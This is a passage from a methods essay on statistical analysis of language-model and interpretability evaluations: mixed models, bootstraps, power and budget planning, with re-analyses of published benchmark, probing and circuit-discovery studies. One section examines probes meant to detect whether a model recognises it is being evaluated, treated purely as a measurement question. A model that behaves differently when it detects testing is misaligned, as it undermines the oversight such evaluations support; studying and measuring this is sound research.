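A mixed model also estimates A's advantage on each task and pulls these estimates toward the overall average. Suppose A leads by 15 points on one task, averaged over the three models, and by 5 points overall. The true leads vary between tasks with a variance of 36, and other sources add 25/3 + 1,600/600 = 11 to the variance of the measured lead on one task. The best prediction therefore keeps 36/47, or 77%, of the task's distance from the average, which gives a lead of 12.7 points. If the task had been tested in only one of the models, the prediction would keep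 about half. This shrinkage, also called partial pooling, makes a researcher less likely to mistake a lucky result for a task that suits A.

A Bayesian mixed model adds a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each parameter's values are before seeing the data. For σb, a researcher might use the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 5 points, which puts half the probability below 3.4 points and 95% below 9.8. The analysis averages over the values of σb that are plausible given both the prior and the scores, so the interval for δ always includes some variation between models. With three models, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with a narrower prior and a wider one.

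*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical analysis. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44 to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83 to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. The hierarchical analysis puts overall accuracy midway between the two domain estimates.

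Luettgau and colleagues say that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their own intervals and so encourage overconfidence. For the two domains, however, they compare error bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. Ordinary standard errors would give 95% intervals of about 44 to 50% and 83 to 85%, practically the same as theirs. The advantage of their approach lies in the overall estimate, which depends on the prior. Their prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but coding and reasoning differ by 1.8 on that scale. A wider prior would be more appropriate for a claim about a third domain.

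They also propose calling two language models equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies within the wider one. This rule can mislead, because an interval from very few observations may be wide enough to contain almost any other. It is safer to choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice and check whether the interval for the difference between the models lies within plus or minus that amount.

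In another of their examples, which is closer to a comparison of methods, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, usually ten times per task and setting. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial distribution, which gives each combination of language model, task and setting its own success probability, fitted these results better than one without this extra variation. These probabilities play the same role as c(task, model), and an analysis without them would count ten attempts at one task as ten separate pieces of evidence.

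### Right-or-wrong answers

When each answer is either right or wrong, a logistic mixed model places the fixed and random effects on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This keeps predicted accuracies between 0 and 100%. An improvement from 80% to 85% is a step of 0.35 in log-odds, which would raise 50% to 59% but 95% only to 96.4%. Two probes with a constant gap in log-odds will therefore show a method-by-task interaction in percentage points. A researcher whose claim is about percentage points should convert the results to predicted accuracies and average them over tasks.

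Having few levels of a random factor is an even greater problem in logistic mixed models, because the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods are made for numerical scores and lme4 fits logistic models by ordinary maximum likelihood. With 200 inputs per cell and accuracies well away from 0 and 100%, a linear mixed model of the percentages correct is usually adequate and easier to interpret.

Keller and colleagues applied generalized linear mixed models, which include logistic mixed models, to the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimates were close to the plain averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower. This added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, and NIST claims it only for well-specified statistical models.

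The regressions also estimated how difficult each question was. Chemistry questions were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent across repeated attempts, but their scores varied more between questions. A researcher would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task and from repeating attempts on the logic task.

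### Averages, cluster-robust errors and bootstraps

The simplest alternative to a mixed model is a t-test on the eight task averages. Luettgau and colleagues object that averaging discards variation at lower levels. This does no harm when estimating δ, because the spread of the task averages already includes the noise from inputs. With complete data and task as the only random facet, the t-test matches the mixed model exactly, including its seven degrees of freedom. When tasks have unequal numbers of inputs, the t-test still weights every task equally, which loses some precision but makes clear that the estimate is an average over tasks.

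Cluster-robust standard errors change the error bar on the overall average but not the average itself. The researcher subtracts the average from each difference, adds up what remains within each task, squares the eight sums, adds the squares and divides by the squared number of observations. The result estimates the variance of the average, however strongly the inputs within a task resemble one another. The method does not assume normal distributions and works well with many clusters. With few clusters, the standard error is biased downward, by about 6% for eight tasks of equal size and about 18% for three models, unless the software applies a correction.

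A version for two crossed facets adds the variance from clustering by task to the variance from clustering by model, then subtracts the variance from clustering by task-model combination, which the sum includes twice. Without a correction for few clusters, this version gives a typical standard error of 2.6 for the two probes.

A bootstrap can also account for the units of replication. Resampling whole tasks, with all their scores, gives nearly the same result as clustering by task. With two random facets, the researcher resamples both. Sellam and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, the multi-bootstrap, with their MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seeds. Each round draws seeds and test examples with replacement and recomputes the difference between the methods, so the spread of the results reflects both sources of uncertainty.

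Here are the typical standard errors that each analysis would give for the running example.

| Analysis | Standard error | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, intercepts only | 0.59 | None about other tasks or models |
| Cluster-robust by task, uncorrected | 2.3 | Other tasks, these models, with many more tasks |
| Task averages and a t-test | 2.42 | Other tasks, these models |
| Cluster-robust by task and model, uncorrected | 2.6 | Other tasks and models, with many more of each |
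| Bootstrap of tasks and models | 3.2 | Other tasks and models, with many more of each |
| Mixed model with all slopes | 3.35 | Other tasks and models |

The bootstrap comes close to 3.35 partly by luck. Resampling three models understates the variation between them by a third, while resampling both facets counts the task–model variation about twice. Three models also allow only ten distinct resamples, and one draw in nine contains the same model three times. The bootstrap works much better with the 25 seeds of the MultiBERTs. When every random facet has many levels, all analyses that include the right facets should give similar results, so a bootstrap or cluster-robust standard error is attractive because it requires fewer assumptions. When there are few levels, a mixed model with Satterthwaite's correction or an explicit prior at least shows how uncertain the variance estimates are.

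### Two re-analyses of published results

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, were early advocates of mixed models for comparing machine-learning systems, though they credit Robertson and Kanoulas with treating test data as random effects in 2012. They re-examined BART+R3F, a training procedure that had held the record for summarising news articles. At its best settings, it scored 44.7 on Rouge-1, which measures the overlap between a summary and a reference, compared with 44.2 for the older BART. Averaged over 30 training runs, covering the six settings considered in the original paper with five new seeds each, BART+R3F scored only 41.1 against BART's 44.2. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001.

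Their mixed model had a random intercept for each text but no term for the settings, so the second p-value overstates the evidence about settings in general. The variance components show that the loss came from the strength of one penalty in the training objective, which accounted for 15.0% of the variance, compared with 0.7% for the seed. They tested only three strengths, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between them. If these were a random sample of possible strengths, the variation between them alone would give the average a standard error of 2.9 points, almost as large as the 3.1-point loss. The improvement therefore depends on choosing the penalty well.

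A larger dispute concerns GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They turned 100 school-level problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 language models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and analysed each model's results with the formula `Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)`, where `Id` is the template.

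The formula lacks a random slope, so it assumes that new names and numbers have the same effect on every template. Długosz and colleagues largely made up for this by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. They found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models, two fewer than when they fitted the formula once per model. After correction for testing 20 models, only the change in phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, remained significant. For one model, they discarded about 40% of the resampled fits because these failed to converge.

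The coefficients also illustrate the difference between log-odds and accuracy. For gemma-2-9b, accuracy fell from 69% to 61%, which is an odds ratio of 0.71. The mixed model gives an odds ratio of 0.43 because it describes the change on a single template. Most templates are very easy or very hard for gemma-2-9b, so a large change in their log-odds changes the average accuracy only a little.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original problems. When they added a measure of number size to the regression, the effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. Part of the original drop may therefore be due to harder arithmetic or the original prompt format.

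These results weaken the claim that the models cannot reason, but don't show that most models do as well on the variants as on the originals. Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for a typical model. If every model had a true drop of 5.3 points, a test with that standard error would detect it about a third of the time, so six or seven of the 20 drops would be significant, close to the eight observed. The 19 drops are not independent evidence, since all the models answered the same 100 originals, which may happen to be easier than their variants. A claim about language models in general needs one mixed model for all 20, with random slopes for both template and model.

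## How many tasks, models, prompts and seeds

The formula for the variance of the mean difference can also be used to predict a study's precision before it is run. In the running example, the researcher has 8 tasks, 3 models and 200 inputs per combination, and wants to know what to add. The table compares five designs, assuming the example's standard deviations are correct. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result when A's true advantage is a given size, here 5 points. The minimum detectable effect is the true advantage, in points, at which power reaches 80%.

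| Design | Tasks | Models | Inputs per combination | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Power for 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 3 | 200 | 3.35 | 12 | 22% |
| Ten times the inputs | 8 | 3 | 2,000 | 3.30 | 12 | 23% |
| Twice the tasks | 16 | 3 | 200 | 2.88 | 11 | 26% |
| Twice the models | 8 | 6 | 200 | 2.80 | 9 | 36% |
| Twice the tasks and models | 16 | 6 | 200 | 2.29 | 7 | 52% |

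Using ten times as many inputs adds 43,200 paired observations but reduces the standard error by only about 1%. Inputs contributed just 0.33 to the original variance of 11.2, so the variance cannot fall by more than 0.33, however many inputs are added.

### Minimum detectable effects with few units

In a large study, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for 80% of estimates to be significant. For the original design, the minimum detectable effect would be 9.4 points.

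With so few tasks and models, the threshold must come from a t-distribution. The original design's 4.6 degrees of freedom raise the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.6 and the minimum detectable effect to 12 points. Judd and colleagues also calculate power this way, using Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom and the noncentral t-distribution, which describes how t-statistics vary when there is a true effect. Their web application does the calculation for designs with two random factors.

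Doubling the tasks and doubling the models give almost the same standard error, but under the correction, doubling the models raises the degrees of freedom to 10, while doubling the tasks lowers them to 3.7. With more tasks, more of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three models, which are too few to estimate it well.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With the original design's typical standard error, a measured lead must exceed 8.9 points to be significant. If the true advantage is 5 points, a significant lead overstates it by more than three quarters. A replication on the same eight tasks could repeat the mistake, because those tasks may happen to suit A. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for psychology and recommends using a new but comparable sample of stimuli, and often a larger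 one.

The researcher would need about 24 tasks and 12 models to detect a 5-point advantage across tasks and models in general with 80% power. In that design, 50 inputs per task-model combination would be nearly as good as 200. A claim about only the three named models needs just 17 tasks. If the researcher can't get nine more models, narrowing the claim to those three is the realistic option.

### Power ceilings

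With three models, the term σ²b/M stays at 16/3 = 5.33 however many tasks the researcher adds, so the standard error never falls below 2.31. Power to detect a 5-point advantage stays at about a quarter. Similarly, with eight tasks, even an unlimited number of models would only reduce the standard error to 2.12 and raise power to about 53%.

Judd and colleagues describe the same ceiling on power in experiments where participants respond to targets such as faces. In their experience, many researchers assume that enough participants will give adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of one research field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets.

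They plot power for up to 4,096 participants when the true effect is half a standard deviation and each condition has its own targets. The ceiling on power depends only on the size of the effect, the number of targets and the variance due to targets. Their formula puts the ceiling at about 20% with 8 targets and about 70% with 32 when targets account for 30% of the variance. If targets account for only 10% of the variance, the ceiling with 8 targets is about 46%. Running both probes on the same tasks raises the ceiling, but a(task) still imposes one.

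Their rules for choosing what to enlarge follow from the formula. If two crossed facets vary about equally, adding levels to the one with fewer helps more. If they have similar numbers of levels, adding levels to the more variable one helps more. In a nested design, adding higher-level units, such as tasks, is usually better because each new task also adds inputs.

For the same number of responses, giving each participant different targets yields more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. For the two probes, this would mean testing each model on its own eight tasks, 24 in all. The task term would fall from 36/8 to 36/24 and the standard error from 3.35 to 2.87. Doubling the tasks for every model would reduce the standard error by about as much, but would require twice as many model-task combinations. But the researcher would have to find 24 datasets, and could no longer tell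 whether A's advantage differs between models or only between the tasks each model received.

### Splitting a budget between tasks and inputs

So far each addition has been free. Suppose that a new task costs Ct, because someone has to find or label a dataset, and each input costs Ci to run. In the simplest case, tasks and the inputs nested in them are the only random facets. A study with T tasks and I inputs per task then costs T(Ct + I·Ci), and its mean has a variance of (σ²a + σ²e/I)/T. Multiplying the two cancels T:

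cost × variance = (Ct + I·Ci)(σ²a + σ²e/I) = Ct·σ²a + Ci·σ²e + I·Ci·σ²a + Ct·σ²e/I.

The best number of inputs per task is therefore the same for any budget, and a larger budget should buy more tasks of the same size. Only the last two terms depend on I. One grows with I and the other shrinks, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

inputs per task = √[(cost of a task / cost of an input) × (σ²e/σ²a)].

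If adding a task takes the same resources as adding 100 inputs, the example's variances of 1,600 within tasks and 36 between tasks give an optimum of √(100 × 44.4), or about 67 inputs per task. Eight tasks with 200 inputs each would take the same resources as 2,400 inputs and give a standard error of 2.35. Fourteen tasks with 67 inputs each would take slightly fewer resources and give a standard error of 2.07. If suitable datasets already exist and adding a task takes no more resources than adding an input, seven inputs per task are enough.

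In a study of one model, the combination term c also varies from task to task and can't be separated from a. The variance between tasks is then 36 + 25 = 61, and the best number of inputs falls to 51.

The number of inputs only needs to be roughly right. With the same budget, using half or twice the best number raises the standard error by only about 6%. The best number depends on σ²a through a square root, so an estimate of σ²a has to be wrong by a factor of four to make the number of inputs wrong by a factor of two. A researcher can therefore choose a good split from rough variance estimates, even if they are too rough to predict the standard error.

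### When models or training runs are expensive

Adding a model can mean renting larger hardware, extracting activations again and adjusting the code to another architecture. Tasks and models are crossed, so the calculation differs from the one for nested inputs. If we ignore the two smaller terms and the cost of running each combination, the variance is σ²a/T + σ²b/M, and the cheapest ratio is

tasks / models = (σa/σb) × √(cost of a model / cost of a task).

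With σa = 6 and σb = 4, the researcher should use 1.5 tasks per model if the two cost the same, and 6 tasks per model if a model costs 16 times as much. The original ratio of 8 tasks to 3 models is right if a model costs about three times as much as a task. The best number of tasks per model grows only with the square root of the cost ratio, so a substantial share of the budget should go to models even when they are expensive. When a model costs 16 times as much as a task, that share is nearly three quarters.

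Seeds enter the formula according to how often the method trains something new. Suppose, as before, that 9 of the 25 units of variance in c come from the seeds used to train the probes. If the researcher trains each probe S times for every combination of task and model, the term σ²c/(TM) becomes

16/(TM) + 9/(TMS).

For a claim about tasks and models in general, using five seeds instead of one reduces the standard error only from 3.35 to 3.30, the same improvement as using ten times as many inputs, so resources are better used elsewhere. For a claim about the two training procedures on these tasks and models, the extra seeds reduce it much more, from 0.84 to 0.64, because little other variation remains.

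The result changes if one training run is used for many tasks. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is usually trained once per model and then applied to every task. If its seed shifted A's advantage by the same amount on all tasks, and this shift still had a variance of 9, the seed would contribute 9/(MS) to the variance of the mean. With three models and one run each, this is 3 instead of 0.375. The divisor is always the number of independent training runs, so testing one trained autoencoder on more tasks does not reduce the seed's contribution. Similarly, if a prompt is used throughout a study, its contribution to the variance shrinks only when more prompts are added.

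The square-root formula also applies to training runs and the inputs used to test them. If one run costs as much as testing on 10,000 inputs and the seed variance is 9, each trained system should be tested on about 1,300 inputs. When runs are expensive, it makes sense to test each one more thoroughly, but a claim about the training procedure still requires more than one run.

### What a pilot can supply

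All these calculations require variance components, which usually come from a pilot. The pilot has to vary every facet the researcher might add to the main study, including models and seeds. The researcher fits a mixed model to the pilot's scores, then puts the estimated variances into the formula with different numbers of tasks, models and inputs. If the main study will be unbalanced or the analysis is logistic, the researcher can use the same variances to simulate complete datasets and calculate power as the share of simulated studies with a significant result.

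The pilot should supply only the variances. Its estimate of A's lead is too imprecise to use as the main study's target effect, and researchers are more likely to continue after a pilot that overstated the effect. A better target is the smallest advantage that would matter to someone choosing between the probes.

The usual objection to pilots, that they estimate variances badly, is correct for the higher-level facets. If a pilot with 8 tasks and 3 models gave an estimate of 4 points for σb, a one-sided 80% upper limit would be about 9 points. About 18% of such pilots would give an estimate of zero, and anyone following the resulting projection would wrongly decide against adding models.

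Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, provides an example from audits that count how many brands a language model recommends. The question is how many times to repeat each prompt. Setting the generalizability coefficient to 0.80 and solving for the number of repeats gives

n = 4 × (variance between repeats / variance between the things compared).

One run of each question was enough for a set of 250 different questions put to three models. For five versions of one question about gifts, each answered ten times by Gemini, the formula gave 56 runs, with an interval from 19 to no upper limit. The variance between repeats was almost the same in both datasets (0.080 and 0.082 on a log scale), and 50 answers were enough to estimate it reasonably well. The interval was so wide because of the variance between the five versions, which was estimated as zero in 35% of bootstrap resamples.

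An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for everyone. Żatuchin withdrew them after learning that they came from synthetic data, and found no support for any fixed number in the real data. The paper also distinguishes reliability from power. With five runs, the reliability coefficient across the 250 questions was 0.96, but comparing two conditions with five runs each on one question would detect a large difference only 15 to 19% of the time.

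### Sensitivity ranges and rankings

A researcher can allow for a poor estimate by repeating the projection with other plausible values. The table shows this for σb, the least certain component in the running example. Each entry is a standard error in points.

| Design | σb = 2 | σb = 4 | σb = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.68 | 3.35 | 5.22 |
| Ten times the inputs | 2.63 | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Twice the tasks | 2.07 | 2.88 | 4.93 |
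| Twice the models | 2.42 | 2.80 | 3.98 |

The projected standard error of the original design nearly doubles between the first column and the last, so a single figure would be misleading. Adding inputs is the worst of the three additions in every column, so that part of the ranking is secure. Whether it is better to add tasks or models depends on σb. The order reverses at about 3.7 points, close to the pilot's estimate of 4, so the ranking of those two is no more reliable than the projected error.

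The researcher can still compare how much each wrong choice would increase the standard error. If σb is really 2, doubling the models gives a standard error 0.35 points larger than doubling the tasks. If σb is really 8, doubling the tasks gives one 0.95 points larger than doubling the models. If the two cost the same, adding models is therefore the safer choice. A useful report of a projection would give the standard error at the estimated value of each uncertain component and at a low and a high value, along with the value at which the recommended design changes.

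Messing's "total evaluation error" framework estimates variance components for items, prompts, judges and their interactions, then uses them in a D study to project errors. Messing tested how reliable the rankings and projected errors are. In one test, judge models assessed the political leaning of 150 texts under five prompts, and Messing used a pilot-sized subset of 30 texts and three prompts to predict the variance of the full study's average. The prediction was within 5.8% when judges chose between two texts, but 25.5% too low when they rated texts from 1 to 5, which makes the predicted standard error about 14% too small.

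Both pilots put the components in the right order and led to the same recommendations as the full data. A separate pilot would probably agree less closely with the full data, because these 30 texts were part of it.

In Messing's simulations, projections picked the best single change to the design 98% of the time in the standard scenario. When adding prompts and adding repeats were almost equally good, the choice between them was little better than chance. When he simulated applying variance components from one kind of language model to another, the projected errors were off by 55 to 154%, but the top recommendation was wrong only 9 to 13% of the time. Rankings of design changes are thus safer to rely on than projected errors when one source of variance clearly dominates.

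For a pilot that only has to find the largest source of variance, Messing suggests at least 30 items, two prompts and three repeats, or 180 model calls costing less than a dollar in total. Estimating the variance between prompts with little bias takes at least three prompts and five repeats. That estimate can still be imprecise, because a variance estimated from three prompts is as uncertain as one estimated from three models. Messing reports that intervals based on so few levels cover the true value only 80 to 90% of the time. To correct them, he recommends a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted statistical model.

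### Different replicates for a safety benchmark and MMLU

Messing applied the framework to two benchmarks that need different replicates. On the 141 responses from AILuminate, disagreement among the three judge models about which responses were safe contributed about 44% of the variance, and the wording of the judging prompt contributed about 4%. MMLU uses a fixed key to score multiple-choice answers, so it has no judges, and differences between questions were the largest source of variance.

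On the safety benchmark, using three judges with three prompts each cut the standard error by 49% compared with the baseline of one judge and one prompt, but took nine times as many calls. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats of every call, took 120 times as many calls as the baseline and reduced the error only slightly further.

The 49% reduction in standard error came at nine times the cost. If all the variance averaged out over items, nine times as many items would cut the standard error by 67%. Extra judges help more than extra items to the extent that judges are lenient or strict in general, because having a judge grade more items doesn't reduce that error. Disagreement about particular items averages out over more items as well as more judges. When Messing held the cost constant and used fewer items to pay for more judges, the standard error fell by only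 9%, so most of the 49% comes from spending more.

The result also depends on the panel of judges. The original judges ranged from a small model to a leading one, and their disagreement about particular items made up 24% of the variance on a subset of 24 items. With three leading closed models as judges, such disagreement made up 61% of the variance on the same items. An evaluator who changes the panel should run a new pilot.

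On MMLU, Messing tested three language models on 200 questions. Differences between questions within a subject category accounted for 43% of the variance of a single answer, and another 21% came from some questions being harder for some models than for others. Prompt wording, including its interaction with the model, accounted for only 2%. Based on the projection, the budget should therefore go to questions first.

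Once the budget covers all 200 questions, the remaining money has to be spent on something else. Repeating the same prompt hardly reduced the error. Spending the same amount on other wordings of the prompt roughly halved it at large budgets.

Prompt wording contributes 2% of the variance of single answers, but the published variance components imply that it accounts for about 80% of the variance of one model's average accuracy when all 200 questions are asked with one prompt. The share is larger because a wording that raises a model's accuracy on average affects all the questions, so averaging over them doesn't reduce its effect. Using five prompts would reduce the standard error from about 6 points to 3.4. The benefit varies by model, since Messing found that prompt effects were small for two of the three models.

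## How inputs, prompts and seeds change interpretability results

Interpretability researchers have begun to measure how much their results depend on prompts, inputs and random seeds. Most of these studies measure how much one method's output changes, whereas a comparison of two methods depends on how much the gap between them changes. The studies therefore show which factors to vary in a comparison, but they seldom report a variance that can be used in the formula.

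### Probes

The simplest probe is a direction in a model's activations, which a researcher finds by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. One set of prompts announces an evaluation, and the other describes ordinary use. To score a direction, the researcher measures how often it ranks a test question above a real user request, then calculates how far that share is from the 50% expected by chance. The score ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is taken from the model layer where it is highest.

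This method does not specify how to word the prompts. Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them into all 36 possible pairs, and used the same task text with every pair. Each pair gave one direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one pair of prompts, the generalizability coefficient Eρ² was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. More items help little because the models' ranking changes with the prompts. This interaction between models and prompts was 13.4 times as large as the one between models and items.

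Two earlier studies reported opposite answers on whether the score rises with model size. Across Noël's 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. The correlations from both earlier studies fall inside that range. Three pairs that shared an evaluation prompt gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

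To check that these slopes were not noise, Noël split the test items in half and computed every slope on each half. The two sets correlated at 0.78, so each prompt pair produces a repeatable pattern across the four models. Both halves use the same models, however, so this does not establish that the pattern is related to size. For a claim about scaling, the model is the unit of replication, and with four models a correlation must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 36 correlations are that strong, about as many as chance would produce if size had no effect. These results show that a trend from one prompt and four models is very weak evidence about scaling, but not that the prompt determines how the score scales.

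The variance between models has only three degrees of freedom, so the figures of 0.8% and 0.018 are imprecise. Noël deliberately made the prompts different, which gives a larger prompt variance than close paraphrases would. The 36 pairs use only 12 prompts, each of which occurs in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Treating them as 36 separate prompts would give the full design a coefficient of 0.629, while the correct crossed analysis gives 0.257.

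Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlation with size was again positive for some prompt pairs and negative for others, and the interaction between models and prompts again accounted for more variance than the differences between models. The sizes of these variance components differed between model families. Models accounted for 3.2% of the variance for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Eρ² was 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2, compared with 0.012 for Qwen2.5 when Noël recalculated it in the same way. On OLMo-2, 83% of the prompt pairs gave a positive correlation, so the choice of pair was less likely to reverse the conclusion.

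Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring code that all fit one published description, which did not specify details such as which layers to include and how the prompt file marks line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. Some of that variance cancels out when one researcher scores every model with the same code. But the coefficient was 0.526 for a claim about one version and only 0.041 for a claim that should hold under any of them, which suggests that the versions also change how the models compare.

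All these figures measure the model. When we compare two probing methods instead, effects that both methods share cancel out, so we can't use the 0.8% to judge how hard it is to separate them. For that, we need to know how much one method's lead over the other changes from prompt to prompt, which Noël did not measure.

In the running example, suppose that probes A and B both depend on a contrasting pair of prompts, and that A's lead varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points. For a claim that also covers other prompts, a study with one pair would have a standard error of 5.2 points instead of 3.35. Using six independent pairs would reduce the standard error to 3.7, whereas adding inputs would barely reduce it.

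Both methods also have to use the same prompts. Noël compared published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models with scores from control directions, which were built with scrambled labels so that they carry no information about testing. The code released with the published scores includes two prompt formats, with no record of which one produced those scores. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. The control averaged 0.148 under one format, about two standard deviations lower, and 0.206 under the other, which is nearly the same. Anyone who compares a new probe with a published score also risks mistaking a difference in prompt format for a difference between methods.

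The control directions scored well partly because most of the test questions are multiple-choice and the user requests are not. A classifier that only counts words correctly ranks 99.3% of pairs made up of a test question and a user request. Two probes could do well by detecting the format, and adding replicates from this dataset would not reveal this.

### Circuits

A circuit-finding algorithm scores each connection in a model by how much the output changes when the researcher replaces the signal passing through it. The algorithm averages these scores over many inputs and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so most researchers approximate them from gradients, often with EAP-IG.

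In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the resulting circuits change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an overlap of 0.56.

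| What changed | Average overlap, all combinations tested | Average overlap, name and year tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The last column makes the rows comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task. Resampling appears to change circuits far more than rewording does. But a new dataset of the same size should change a circuit about as much as resampling does, and here the change was much smaller. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, those from resampled inputs disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with about 15% in the other two conditions. The conditions therefore probably differed in more than the source of variation, so the order of the rows is weak evidence about which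 source matters most.

Part of the instability comes from the final step, in which the algorithm keeps or drops each connection. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs is about half the mean, and for the gradient approximation it often exceeds the mean. Averaging over many inputs removes most of this noise, but connections near the cut-off still appear in one circuit and not in the next. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the year task, 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

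Changing the method's settings had the largest effect. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, some settings gave circuits that overlapped with the most typical one by only 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the name task. The two name-task circuits, with six and nine connections, shared only one. Neither matched the full model on more than about a third of inputs, so we can learn little from their disagreement about how the model picks the name. The year task is more troubling because its two circuits, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three, yet both matched the model on about 80% of inputs.

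Researchers usually compare circuit-finding algorithms by how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, and that score can be stable even when the circuits are not. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task, circuits from resampled inputs had an average overlap of only 0.33, but their error rate stayed near 21%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A comparison of error rates needs a standard error for the error rate. Overlap matters when the claim is that a circuit's particular connections produce the behaviour.

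Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on the verb task meets this threshold. They tested one family of gradient-based algorithms on three simple language tasks, so the figures may differ for other algorithms or for less rigid behaviour.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the causes of this instability and reduced some of it. EAP-IG changes the input step by step from a corrupted version to the original, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in a connection's signal. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the signal during that step. They drew four sets of 1,000 inputs from a pool of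 about 10,000 and found a circuit from each. The circuits overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful to the model. The six pairwise overlaps are not independent measurements, because each set enters three of them. The result is more convincing because it held in four models and on three tasks.

Rewording is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 inputs generated from sentence templates. For GPT-2 small on the verb task, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but barely overlapped between groups. Circuits also depended on the template on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Inputs are therefore nested in templates, and a circuit averaged over all inputs depends on the mix of templates. For a claim about the task in general, the number of templates matters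 more than the number of inputs, as with the mathematics problems that Qiu studied.

An overlap of almost zero and the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues measured for paraphrases may both be right, although they seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, where the split between templates is clearest, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide large differences between single inputs.

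Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Researchers can still estimate an average over templates, just as they can over tasks. The problem is more serious for someone who wants to use a circuit to control a model, because the circuit has to work on whichever template comes next. In one of their examples, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when applied to another. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits from different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits from different tasks.

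Faithfulness scores also vary widely from input to input, which Wu and colleagues consider mostly harmless. They divide the change in the circuit's output by the change in the full model's output, and define unfaithfulness as the distance between that ratio and 1. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.2, the gap is only 0.19 but the unfaithfulness is 19. One input in the verb task had an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most inputs from the same template had low values. A few such inputs could decide which of two algorithms has the better average. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the gaps themselves, or by dividing the average gap by the average change in the full model's output.

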